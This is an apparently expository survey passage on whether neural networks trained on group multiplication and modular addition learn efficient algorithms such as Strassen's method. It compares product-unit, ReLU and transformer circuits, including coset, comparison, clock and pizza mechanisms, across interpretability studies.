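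The likely cause is a poor distribution of units among the parts. At width 53, an exact network needs exactly seven units for each of the seven 2 by 2 parts and one for each of the other four. A unit that has settled in a part with enough units can't make up for a shortage in another, because the two parts no longer interact. If 49 units were assigned to the seven 2 by 2 parts at random, an even split would occur about once in 35,000 runs, and on average nearly seven units would be in the wrong part. Training distributes the units better than chance, but not well enough to make exact runs typical. With 72 units, there are nearly ten for each 2 by 2 part, and the problem disappears.

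M₅(2) behaves similarly. It has four parts that need one unit each, six that need three each, and two of type II with d = 4, for which 21 units each are enough. At width 32, the median loss was 0.013. At width 64, it was 0.00036, and nearly all the error was in the two large parts. These had medians of 21 and 19 units, while the ten smaller parts had exactly the expected number of units and no error beyond rounding. At width 80, the two large parts had 26 and 25 units, and the total loss fell to 4.4 × 10⁻⁸.

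The clearest example of Strassen's saving in a full run comes from a smaller group with 16 elements, two 2 by 2 representations of type I, and a minimal width of 24. At that width, each 2 by 2 part had a median of seven units, and the median losses for the two parts were 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 1.2 × 10⁻¹³. Some of the successful runs must therefore have used exactly seven units. These runs started from ordinary random weights, without any information about which representations exist. The median total loss was still 0.002, which in this group corresponds to one missing schoolbook product.

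### How far the comparison with Strassen goes

Shutman and colleagues conclude that "the network effectively implements efficient matrix multiplication in the sense of Strassen". De Groote's theorem implies that this is literally true for 2 by 2 parts that are exact with seven units. The result is stronger than learning to multiply explicit matrices, because the network also has to learn the matrices.

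The unit counts at larger widths suggest that training does not favor such methods. The table below gives the median number of units per part at the width just large enough for short schemes and at the larger width where the loss became negligible. A₅ is a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects.

| Part | Ordinary rules | Short scheme | Units at the tight width | Units at the larger width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
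| Group of order 16, two 2 by 2 parts | 8 | 7 | 7 and 7 | 9 and 9 |
| S₄, 2 by 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| S₄, two 3 by 3 parts | 27 | 23 | 23 and 22 | 27 and 26 |
| A₅, two 3 by 3 parts | 27 | 23 | 28 and 27 | 33 and 34 |
| A₅, 4 by 4 | 64 | 48 | 54 | 72 |
| A₅, 5 by 5 | 125 | 93 | 83 | 127 |
| M₅(2), two parts of type II with d = 4 | 32 | 21 | 21 and 19 | 26 and 25 |

In most parts, the networks that reliably reached a negligible loss had at least as many units as the ordinary rules require. They might still have used a short scheme and spread its products over several units, but the unit counts are not evidence that they did. The main exception is M₅(2), where the networks had 25 or 26 units and the ordinary rules require 32. However, the schoolbook method for matrices needs only 3 · 8 = 24 products if each complex multiplication uses three real products, so these networks didn't need Strassen's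 saving either.

At the tight widths, as in the experiments on explicit matrices, the network had room only for a short scheme. The experimenters also chose product units, which already have the form of a bilinear algorithm. Even then, at width 55 the S₄ network had a median of eight units in its 2 by 2 part, enough for the schoolbook method, while one of its 3 by 3 parts was one unit short and had a loss of 0.00088.

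The potential saving is also small. Strassen's method saves one of the eight units in each 2 by 2 part, or seven of 60 in the dihedral group. A network with 60 units would not need the method if it distributed them correctly.

### When units do not correct each other

Strassen's algorithm requires the errors in its products to cancel. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed training that does not lead units to cancel each other's errors in this way. The network had squaring units and was trained on the complete table, with its outputs kept very small while it learned its features. The loss was cross-entropy, which measures how much probability the network assigns to the right answer.

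When the outputs are small, this loss is almost a sum of separate contributions from each unit, so each unit improves its match with the multiplication table independently. He and colleagues proved that, for almost every random start, each unit ends up with a single representation, together with its complex conjugate if the two differ. They also proved that the unit's weights form rank-one matrices.

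For a real 2 by 2 representation, and leaving aside the squared terms that have to cancel, the resulting unit computes

(xᵀρ(a)y) · (yᵀρ(b)z)

and adds the result to the outputs in proportion to xᵀρ(c)z, where x, y and z are directions in the plane. If x, y and z point along the axes, the expression is one schoolbook product, such as a₁₁b₁₂ going into c₁₂. In general it is a schoolbook product in a rotated basis. This agrees with Derksen's result that no rank-one term matches the matrix-multiplication tensor better than a schoolbook product does.

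Strassen's p₁ is a unit whose weights for a, b and c each form a matrix of rank two, and every exact scheme with seven products contains such a unit. He and colleagues showed that states of rank above one are unstable in their setting, so a small disturbance makes a unit leave them. Units trained this way therefore can't form Strassen's method in any basis, and they need at least eight products to compute a 2 by 2 part exactly.

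The two results are compatible because the training differs. Shutman and colleagues used squared error with outputs of normal size, so each unit's corrections depend on what the other units of its representation already contribute. They also kept the number of units low. These conditions allow a method that relies on cancellation to develop. The networks that He and colleagues study are wide and don't need an exact table, since cross-entropy only requires the right output to be the largest.

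In S₄, units specialized in larger representations more often than smaller ones, apparently because more of a unit's random starting weights fall into a larger representation. This helps explain why larger parts tend to receive more units, but it doesn't ensure that each part receives as many as it needs.

### Learning from part of the table

The results so far concern networks trained on every pair of elements. Group multiplication became a popular task because networks can also learn it from part of the table. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo a prime number, with some of the pairs held back. It soon fitted the training pairs but failed on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the held-back pairs jumped to 100 percent, a delayed improvement they called grokking.

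A lookup table can fit the training pairs but can't predict the products of other pairs. A solution based on representations can, because it uses the same few units for every pair. In a common explanation, training first finds a solution that only fits the examples, and a more efficient one gradually replaces it. Researchers still disagree about how this happens and whether it requires a penalty on the size of the weights.

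Shutman and colleagues also observed grokking in their product-unit networks. They report that when the table was incomplete, the units again sorted by representation. The amount of the table a network needed depended on the group and the network's width. Their proof that the parts evolve independently doesn't cover incomplete tables, and He and colleagues leave the analysis of grokking as an open problem.

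The product-unit networks also learned longer expressions, in which a or b occurs more than once. For aba, a network with 64 units reached a loss of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ on S₄ with the complete table, while the best upper bound that Shutman and colleagues derived for the rank was 342. For M₅(2), the bound was 152, and a network with 64 units brought the loss below 10⁻⁷. These bounds are therefore probably far from the true minimum, although a very small loss could also come from a close approximation instead of an exact method.

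### Standard activations

The final set of experiments replaced the product units with ordinary ones. Shutman and colleagues tried ReLU, squaring and the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. These are the median accuracies over 20 runs on the complete table:

| Group | Units | ReLU | Sigmoid | Squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄ | 32 | 98.4% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dihedral, order 32 | 32 | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
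| M₅(2) | 48 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| A₅ | 90 | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |

The networks gave the right answers, but their outputs were not close to the exact table. For the dihedral group, a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1/32 (about 0.031). The highest final loss among the 20 runs was 0.022 with ReLU and 0.014 with squaring. A squaring network needs at least 53 units to reproduce this group's table exactly, so the runs with 32 units could not have used a complete version of Strassen's method.

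Networks of ordinary units can also generalize to pairs left out of training. On M₅(2) with the expression aba, networks of 64 ReLU units trained on 70 percent of the pairs reached a median accuracy of 100 percent on the rest. On the dihedral group of order 16 with the expression aab, networks of 48 ReLU units trained on 80 percent of the pairs reached 92 percent.

The weights of the ReLU networks again show blocks that correspond to representations, but with more noise than in product-unit networks. Shutman and colleagues suggest that an ordinary activation behaves roughly like a polynomial with a few terms, one of which multiplies the two inputs. They call these results preliminary. They don't report how many products a ReLU network computes, and that number can't be read from the width the way it can in a product-unit network.

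## What ReLU networks and transformers do on the same task

Product units multiply their inputs by design, while ReLU units only add their inputs and set negative totals to zero. Networks of ReLU units still learn group multiplication, but researchers who have analyzed them disagree about whether they multiply matrices internally. Strassen's method is relevant only if they do, in which case one could count the multiplications and check whether the network uses fewer than the standard method, as Strassen's does.

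### The claim that the hidden layer multiplies matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units works in three steps:

1. The weights into the hidden layer turn the elements a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of a representation.
2. The ReLU units multiply the two matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output for each element c is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c = ab.

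Only the second step multiplies together numbers that depend on the input. In the third step, ρ(c)⁻¹ is the same for every input, so the output weights can contain it.

Their main example was a network with 128 hidden units, trained on 40 percent of the multiplication table of S₅, the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects. Two representations accounted for almost everything the network had learned. The sign representation is 1 for rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others, and the standard representation assigns a 4 by 4 matrix to each rearrangement. The weights on each input were 93 percent standard and 7 percent sign. Of the hidden units, 119 belonged to the standard representation, seven to the sign, and two were always off.

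The researchers then split the variation in the 119 standard units' results into parts:

| Part | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Entries of ρ(a) | 39.6% |
| Entries of ρ(b) | 37.1% |
| Entries of ρ(ab) | 11.3% |
| Anything else | 12.1% |

The network's performance depends on the small share for ρ(ab). Removing it raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing, while removing the other parts changed nothing. Replacing the units' results with exact entries of ρ(ab) lowered the loss by 70 percent.

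These tests show that the hidden layer contains ρ(ab), but not that the units computed it by multiplying ρ(a) and ρ(b). The output layer can only form weighted sums, so the hidden layer of any network that answers correctly must already contain something that depends on the product ab. Even a lookup table with one unit per pair (a, b) contains ρ(ab) in this sense, because each entry of the matrix is a sum over the units, with each unit weighted by the value of that entry for its pair.

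Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication itself only for the sign. If s and t are the signs of a and b, four ReLU units can compute

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

This holds because s and t are always 1 or −1, so the units only need to detect whether the two signs agree. The researchers expected larger matrices to work similarly, and gave a formula that multiplies any two numbers from −1, 0 and 1, again with four units. The formula needs a constant of −1 inside each unit, but the hidden layer of their main network had no constants. That network was also too small, because an exact product of 4 by 4 matrices takes at least 34 multiplications, which would need at least 136 units at four each, and the standard representation had 119.

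### Cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the groups of permutations of five and six objects. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign of the permutation.

Their account uses subgroups, which are parts of a group that are themselves groups. The 24 rearrangements in S₅ that don't move the object in place 1 form a subgroup. Following each of them with the same further rearrangement gives a set of 24 called a coset. This subgroup has five cosets, one for each place where the object in place 1 can end up.

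In the trained networks, a unit's weights for the elements of a coset were nearly identical. For more than 99.2 percent of the units, the researchers found a subgroup whose cosets reduced the variation, and for the vast majority of these units, less than a millionth of the variance remained.

One unit, for example, helps test whether ab sends place 1 to place 5. The element b acts first and moves the object from place 1 to some place k, so ab sends 1 to 5 exactly when a sends k to 5. The unit assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It takes the value of the place that a sends to 5 and subtracts the value of the place to which b sends 1. If the difference is zero, the two places are the same and ab sends 1 to 5. If it is positive, the unit is active and lowers the outputs of all elements that send 1 to 5. ReLU turns negative differences into zero, so a second unit with the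 signs reversed can detect those.

This unit compares two numbers without multiplying them. The comparison also explains a result that the matrix account does not predict. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value in trained networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The absolute value registers negative differences as well as positive ones, so each unit becomes a better test of whether the two numbers differ.

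The coset account also fits what looks like the strongest evidence for the matrix account. In the main network, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance of the outputs. The trace of the standard representation for abc⁻¹ is the number of positions that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts these positions therefore produces the same outputs as one that multiplies matrices and takes the trace.

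Units that tested for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for units that tested for cosets of different but equivalent subgroups, even though such units often share a representation. The network therefore seems to combine units by coset. Describing units by coset can't be equivalent to describing them by representation, because S₅ has 156 subgroups and only seven basic representations.

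### A circuit made of comparisons

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both accounts describe single units correctly but don't explain how the units work together. The first treats the ReLU step as a black box. The second allows many choices of values for the cosets, some of which would produce wrong answers, and gives little detail about the output weights. It also doesn't explain why each unit uses only one representation.

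Their own account starts from sets of vectors that a representation permutes. For instance, the matrices of the standard representation of S₅ permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each place. A complete circuit has one unit for every pair of vectors in the set, or 25 here. These units all share the same values for the places.

The triangle group gives a smaller example, since its six movements are the rearrangements of three corners. Give the corners the values 1, 0 and −1. The circuit has nine units, one for each pair of corners i and j:

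unit(i, j) = ReLU(value of the corner that a sends to j − value of the corner to which b sends i)

The output for c is minus the sum of three units, unit(1, c(1)), unit(2, c(2)) and unit(3, c(3)), where c(i) is the corner to which c sends i. Suppose b is the turn that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and a is the flip that swaps corners 2 and 3. The units then have these results:

| | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 |
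|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| i = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| i = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For i = 2 and j = 1, a sends corner 1 to itself, which has the value 1, and b sends corner 2 to corner 3, which has the value −1, so the difference is 2. The outputs are:

| c | Output |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1 |
| Turn sending 1 to 2 | −1 |
| Turn sending 1 to 3 | −2 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | −2 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | −2 |
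| Swap 1 and 3 | 0 |

The largest output belongs to the swap of 1 and 3, which is the correct product.

The circuit is correct for every input. If c = ab, all three differences are zero and so is the output. If c is any other element, at least one difference is not zero. The three differences add up to zero, because each corner's value is added once and subtracted once, so at least one must be positive, which makes the output negative. The same argument works for five places, where 25 ReLU units give the right answer for all 14,400 pairs.

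This circuit doesn't compute a full matrix product, and its hidden layer doesn't receive the full matrices. From a, the layer gets the values of the places that a sends to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These five numbers come from applying a's matrix to one fixed vector, and only four are independent, whereas ρ(a) has 16 entries. The circuit then makes 25 comparisons, fewer than the 34 or more multiplications in an exact matrix product.

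For the sign, Wu and colleagues found a shorter version of the four-unit formula. When s and t are each 1 or −1, st = 1 − |s − t|, so two ReLU units and a constant are enough.

The size of these circuits accounts for something that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Multiplying each matrix of the standard representation by the sign gives another representation with 4 by 4 matrices. Networks learned it much less often than the standard one, although multiplying its matrices takes just as much work. Comparisons are a different matter:

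| Representation of S₅ | Multiplications, schoolbook | Vectors in the smallest set | Units in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 4 by 4 | 64 | 5 | 25 |
| First 5 by 5 | 125 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign, 4 by 4 | 64 | 10 | 100 |
| Second 5 by 5 | 125 | 12 | 144 |
| 6 by 6 | 216 | 20 | 400 |

According to Wu and colleagues, ranking the representations by set size, but not by matrix size, matches how often networks learn them. None of the 50 networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* learned the 6 by 6 representation. If the networks multiplied matrices, one would expect them to learn the two 4 by 4 representations about equally often.

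### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

An explanation can fit a network's weights and still miss something that the network's answers depend on. Wu and colleagues therefore used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated the margin by which its correct output exceeds every wrong one. They then calculated how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. For any input where the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right.

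A good explanation makes this quicker than trying every input. In the comparison circuit, all pairs of elements are equivalent, so running the idealised network on a single pair gives its lead for all of them. These are the results for 100 networks trained on S₅:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all pairs | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Comparison circuit, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
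| Comparison circuit, the 55 networks that fit it on inspection | 91.7% | – |
| Cosets alone | 0% | – |

The average guarantee was 50.4 percent because it was close to 100 percent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. The explanation failed for 48 percent of the networks on S₄ and 78 percent of those on A₅. In these networks, either some pairs of vectors had no unit, or the fixed vector differed from unit to unit.

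The guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than a high guarantee would be for it, because a low guarantee can also come from translating the explanation clumsily into a proof, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They object more directly to the experiments that supported the coset account, which they repeated on networks that had learned the rotations of a regular polygon with 53 sides, a group with no subgroups that could supply useful cosets. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also cut the loss in these networks, from 0.071 to 0.0045. The improvement therefore shows that the sign of the difference doesn't matter in a unit's computation, which is true of more than one method.

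How the unexplained networks work is still an open question, but there are signs that they don't contain a full matrix product either. Where the fixed vector varied, it stayed within a plane, so on S₅ the standard units received at most eight independent numbers from each matrix instead of 16. In all the groups with real representations that the researchers examined, a unit's weights for a, b and c each formed a matrix of rank close to one. Like the rank-one squaring units that He and colleagues analysed, such units could not carry out Strassen's method, even if ReLU were a good substitute for multiplication.

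### Transformers

In a transformer, products could also arise in attention. Chughtai and colleagues trained transformers with one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden units, as well as networks without attention. They used seven groups and four random starts for each:

| Groups | What they consist of | Share of ρ(ab) in the hidden layer, without attention | Share in transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
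| C₁₁₃, C₁₁₈ | Rotations of polygons with 113 and 118 sides | 12.0%, 13.3% | 16.8%, 17.1% |
| D₅₉, D₆₁ | Rotations and reflections of polygons with 59 and 61 sides | 12.4%, 12.5% | 10.9%, 11.1% |
| S₅, S₆ | Rearrangements of five and six objects | 12.1%, 9.0% | 10.2%, 9.4% |
| A₅ | Rearrangements of five objects with sign 1 | 10.3% | 8.2% |

The transformers used fewer representations than the networks without attention. On C₁₁₃ they used three or four, compared with ten to fifteen. Two of the four transformers on S₅ relied on the standard representation, and the other two relied on its product with the sign representation.

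The similar shares suggest that the transformers' hidden layers hold the same kind of information, but they still don't show whether the units multiplied two matrices or compared a few numbers. The researchers did not search the attention heads for products, because attention had played no important part in earlier work on modular addition. Neither Stander and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues analysed transformers, so all the evidence that units compare numbers comes from networks with one hidden layer and no attention.

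### Which solutions training reaches

Two studies from late 2026 instead start from the task and work out what a trained network must end up with.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, studied Latin squares, which are tables where every symbol occurs once in each row and once in each column. Every group's multiplication table is a Latin square, but most Latin squares don't come from a group. They considered a ReLU network that is given only a fixed fraction of the cells and fits them by a set margin with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Weight decay pushes training towards such solutions.

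For commutative groups, where ab = ba, all of these smallest solutions provably predict the missing cells with accuracy approaching 100 percent as the groups grow. No learning method can do this for a random table. One experiment used addition modulo 97 with the names of the inputs and outputs scrambled, which leaves the group's structure intact. All 30 runs learned the table, with a median accuracy of 100 percent on the hidden cells. In 24 runs on irregular tables, the final accuracy was below 0.14 percent, less than the 1 percent expected from guessing, because the networks repeated symbols already seen in the same row or column.

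The theorem has little bearing on Strassen's method, because the basic representations of a commutative group are single complex numbers. Multiplying two of them can take three real products instead of four, but there are no larger matrices to multiply. Gu and colleagues also trained networks on non-commutative groups with 64 elements and found that the networks learn a coarse part of the answer before the exact element. Their guarantee doesn't extend to these groups.

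For non-commutative groups, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated before training which representations a network would use. They looked for the representations with the smallest total size that distinguish all the group's elements. On S₅, two candidates meet this criterion, the standard representation and its product with the sign. They tie because each takes up 16 of the 120 dimensions available to the input weights. The difference between 25 and 100 units in the table above may explain why networks without attention usually learn the first.

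The prediction held up well. In ordinary training, the share of the squared input weights in one of the two predicted spaces rose from about 13 percent, the level expected by chance, to a median of 90.5 percent. These networks took a median of 64,050 steps to grok, while a network confined to the predicted space from the start took 150. A network left with only the sign could only narrow the answer to the 60 even or the 60 odd rearrangements, so no amount of training could raise its accuracy above one in 60.

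Jeong and colleagues also argue that a network needs the whole 16-dimensional space. The score that most clearly separates right from wrong answers is a trace, which expands into products of entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b), and a missing entry removes every product that contains it. Networks that they confined to part of the space did stall short of full accuracy. This doesn't establish that the networks compute a full matrix product, because the experiments normally confined the output weights along with the input weights. In the comparison circuit for S₅, the input weights for *a* span only four dimensions and those for *b* another four, while the output weights span all 16. Such a network would also lose accuracy if confined to part of the space, even though it never multiplies two matrices.

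## Other tasks with a known fast algorithm

A network can learn a task without using the textbook method. Comparison circuits like the one for S₅, for example, give correct answers without multiplying any matrices. Researchers have examined networks trained on several other tasks that have a well-known efficient algorithm. The networks came closest to that algorithm when their size or design allowed few alternatives, as with Strassen's method when the hidden layer had only seven units.

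### Modular addition fits in three hidden units

Addition modulo n wraps around at n, as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The textbook method adds the two numbers and subtracts n if the sum is n or more. It takes one addition, one comparison and at most one subtraction.

A very small network can do this. Let the input weights turn each one-hot list into the number it stands for, and use three hidden units:

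- u₁ = ReLU(a + b)
- u₂ = ReLU(a + b − n + 1)
- u₃ = ReLU(a + b − n)

For whole numbers, u₂ − u₃ is 1 if a + b is at least n and 0 otherwise, so s = u₁ − n(u₂ − u₃) is the answer. If each output c gets the score 2cs − c², output c = s has the largest score. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the three units give 14, 3 and 2, so s = 14 − 12 = 2. Outputs 1, 2 and 3 then score 3, 4 and 3.

None of the studies below reports this solution, although their networks typically had hundreds of hidden units. This is probably partly because weight decay works against the large weights that the solution needs to give the right answer even a small lead. For n = 113, the constants −c² reach −12,544, while the right answer scores only 1 higher than the next best.

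### The clock: adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the pairs. They found that it places the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go around k times. Adding numbers then corresponds to adding angles, which the network can do with two identities:

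cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The score of each output c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. For example, to add 8 and 6 on a clock face, start with their angles, 240 and 180 degrees. The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of ½ and a sine of √3/2, which is the position of 2, at 60 degrees.

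With one circle and n = 113, the right answer scores 1, only slightly more than the best wrong answer, which scores 0.9985. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.59.

In support of this account, Nanda and colleagues found that sums of the hidden units' results matched the cosines and sines of w(a + b), with more than 90 percent of the variance explained. Replacing the network's outputs with a weighted sum of five cosines lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

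Together, the two identities give the product of two complex numbers, so a network could use Gauss's shortcut to compute it with three real multiplications instead of four. As with the matrix ρ(ab) in the networks trained on S₅, finding the cosine and sine in the hidden layer does not show how the network computed them.

### The pizza: averaging points

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that do modular addition without multiplying their inputs. Such a network represents the two inputs as points on a circle and averages them. On a clock face, 8 and 6 sum to 2, and their average lies on the line through 1 and 7. Every pair that sums to 2 has its average on that line, and each other sum has its own line. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name pizza.

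The average may lie on either side of the centre, so the network needs a function that ignores its sign. Zhong and colleagues describe a circuit based on the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

It takes four absolute values per circle. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), eight ReLU units are enough to compute them.

The method fails when the two points are opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 1, 7 and 2, 8 both have their average at the centre, so the method can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Combining circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on the others. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8 percent of the pairs, and three circles together gave it for 91.4 percent.

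Zhong and colleagues distinguished pizzas from clocks by checking whether the score of the right answer depends on the difference a − b. It should depend on a − b in a pizza, where the average moves towards the centre as the points move apart, but not in a clock. A network with attention fixed to be uniform behaved like a pizza. The pizza formula explained about 99.2 percent of the variance in its outputs, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. A network with ordinary attention behaved more like a clock.

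Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task met the strict test for circles, and for transformers with two to four layers the share was 6 to 12 percent. Some of the others arranged the numbers roughly along a line. The three-unit method would also arrange them this way, but Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later work, so it is unclear whether any had learned something close to the textbook algorithm.

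### Clock-like outputs from units that only add

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a clock and a pizza. In both, a typical first-layer unit receives a sum of the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

and applies ReLU to it. The numbers φ and ψ are called phases and differ from unit to unit. The inputs to the units of one frequency formed a filled disc in both networks, as the pizza predicts, whereas a clock would give only the rim. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

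*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies the same test of dependence on a − b to networks trained on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules. All the networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on a scale from 0 to 1, where networks that use the pizza algorithm score low.

But the test uses only the outputs, and units that merely add can produce clock-like outputs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) considers ReLU units of the form above with random, independent phases, where the unit's weight into output c is cos(wc + φ + ψ). Averaged over all phases, such a unit contributes

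4/(3π²) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to output c. This is the clock formula multiplied by about 0.135, with no dependence on a − b. The paper proves that a network of such units gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows.

Each unit is a poor guide by itself. According to Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, the variance of one unit's contribution to the right answer is about 0.23, so its typical deviation is 0.48, more than three times its average. The errors largely cancel when many units are added up. Swaroop built such networks for addition modulo 97, with these average accuracies:

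| Hidden units | ReLU | Squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 36.5% | 95.6% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 99.97% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 100% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100% |

The ReLU networks Swaroop trained had an even simpler structure. Their input weights were close to square waves instead of smooth cosines. A square wave switches between one positive and one negative value. A unit with these weights is on only if a and b both lie in the regions where its weights are positive. In effect, it multiplies two yes-or-no values, as a threshold gate does.

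He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out what the units compute together, which they call majority voting. They trained networks with 512 ReLU units on the complete table for addition modulo 23. Each unit ended up with one frequency, all 11 frequencies occurred, and the phases within each frequency were spread evenly. For squaring units with this pattern, they proved that the output for c is proportional to

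−1 + (n/2)[c = a + b] + (n/4)[c = 2a] + (n/4)[c = 2b]

where each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds modulo n and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5. Outputs 6 and 10 score 4.75 each, and all others score −1. The two false peaks remain however many units the network has, but they don't affect the answer, because the right output is still the largest. An exact table would require them to cancel. A product-unit network could compute this one exactly with 34 units.

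For the broader class of group composition tasks, He and colleagues found the same even spread of frequencies when the group was commutative. This spread may depend on training many units together, since *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with a single hidden unit need not settle on one frequency.

### How many frequencies a network learns

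A network doesn't need every frequency if a few put the correct answer safely ahead of the others. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare trained networks with the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical way to split one modular calculation into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 · 13, a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. For example, the numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Between 0 and 90, only 10 is on both lists. A product equal to n has at most log₂n factors greater than 1, so the theorem needs at most that many smaller calculations.

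A unit whose frequency divides n can respond to such a remainder exactly. For example, when n = 66, a unit with frequency 11 has the same weight for all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. When n is a prime such as 67, no frequency gives an exact match like this, but nearby points on the circle still have similar weights. McCracken and colleagues call these sets of nearby points approximate cosets, and they call the method the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and a few frequencies together are enough to identify the correct one.

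They proved that a few random frequencies are enough to give the right answer a comfortable lead. By their formula, six frequencies for n = 113 give a lead of more than 0.6 with a probability of at least 90 percent. For n = 1,000,000, 13 frequencies give a lead of more than 1.3 with the same probability. Consistent with this trend, the number of frequencies in the trained networks grew roughly like the logarithm of n, for both prime and composite n.

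The one exception was networks with a single hidden layer that received one-hot lists. They learned about n/2 frequencies, as in the majority-voting experiments. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding, which turns each input number into a shorter list before the hidden layer, reduced the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

The researchers had expected networks trained on composite n to implement the theorem exactly. For n = 66, the networks favoured frequencies that divide n, but they often learned only one of these, along with others that don't divide n. They therefore use as many parts as the theorem does, but the parts compute different things. The logarithmic number of frequencies also doesn't establish that the whole method is efficient, because the number of units needed per frequency is unknown.

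### Composing long sequences

Suppose a network receives k elements of a group and must return their product. Multiplying from left to right takes k − 1 multiplications in k − 1 steps. Multiplying neighbours in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, takes the same number of multiplications but only about log₂k rounds. For eight elements, both methods use seven multiplications, but working from left to right takes seven steps while pairing takes three rounds.

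A network with one hidden layer can do neither, because it has no place to store intermediate results. It has to combine all k elements at once. In the analysis in *Sequential Group Composition*, each hidden unit adds up numbers from all the elements and raises the total to the k-th power. The product of three numbers, for example, takes four such units:

xyz = [(x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ + (x − y − z)³]/24

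The number of units doubles with each additional factor. For a cyclic group and k inputs, this construction gives a width of (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) times half the number of elements, rounded down. For a group of ten elements, this is 30 units for two inputs, 80 for three and 28,160 for ten. In 2,205 training runs, the width networks needed grew in line with this formula.

Deeper networks avoid this problem. The paper constructs two by hand. One is a recurrent network, which applies the same layer repeatedly, and its width doesn't depend on k. The other has about log₂k layers and multiplies elements in pairs. A recurrent network trained on pairs of cyclic groups had weights that roughly fit the construction, but there is no proof that gradient descent finds either method. Neither construction uses Strassen's reduction in the number of products, since both allow 3d³ products for combining two elements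 in a d by d representation.

Language models provide better evidence that training can find a method that needs few layers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, two families of transformers, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The model had to give the order of the objects after every step. The parallel scan is a standard algorithm for computing such running products. In the first round, each position combines its own rearrangement with the one before it. In later rounds, it combines its result with the result from two positions back, then four, then eight, and so on. After seven rounds, every position has the product of all the rearrangements up to that point.

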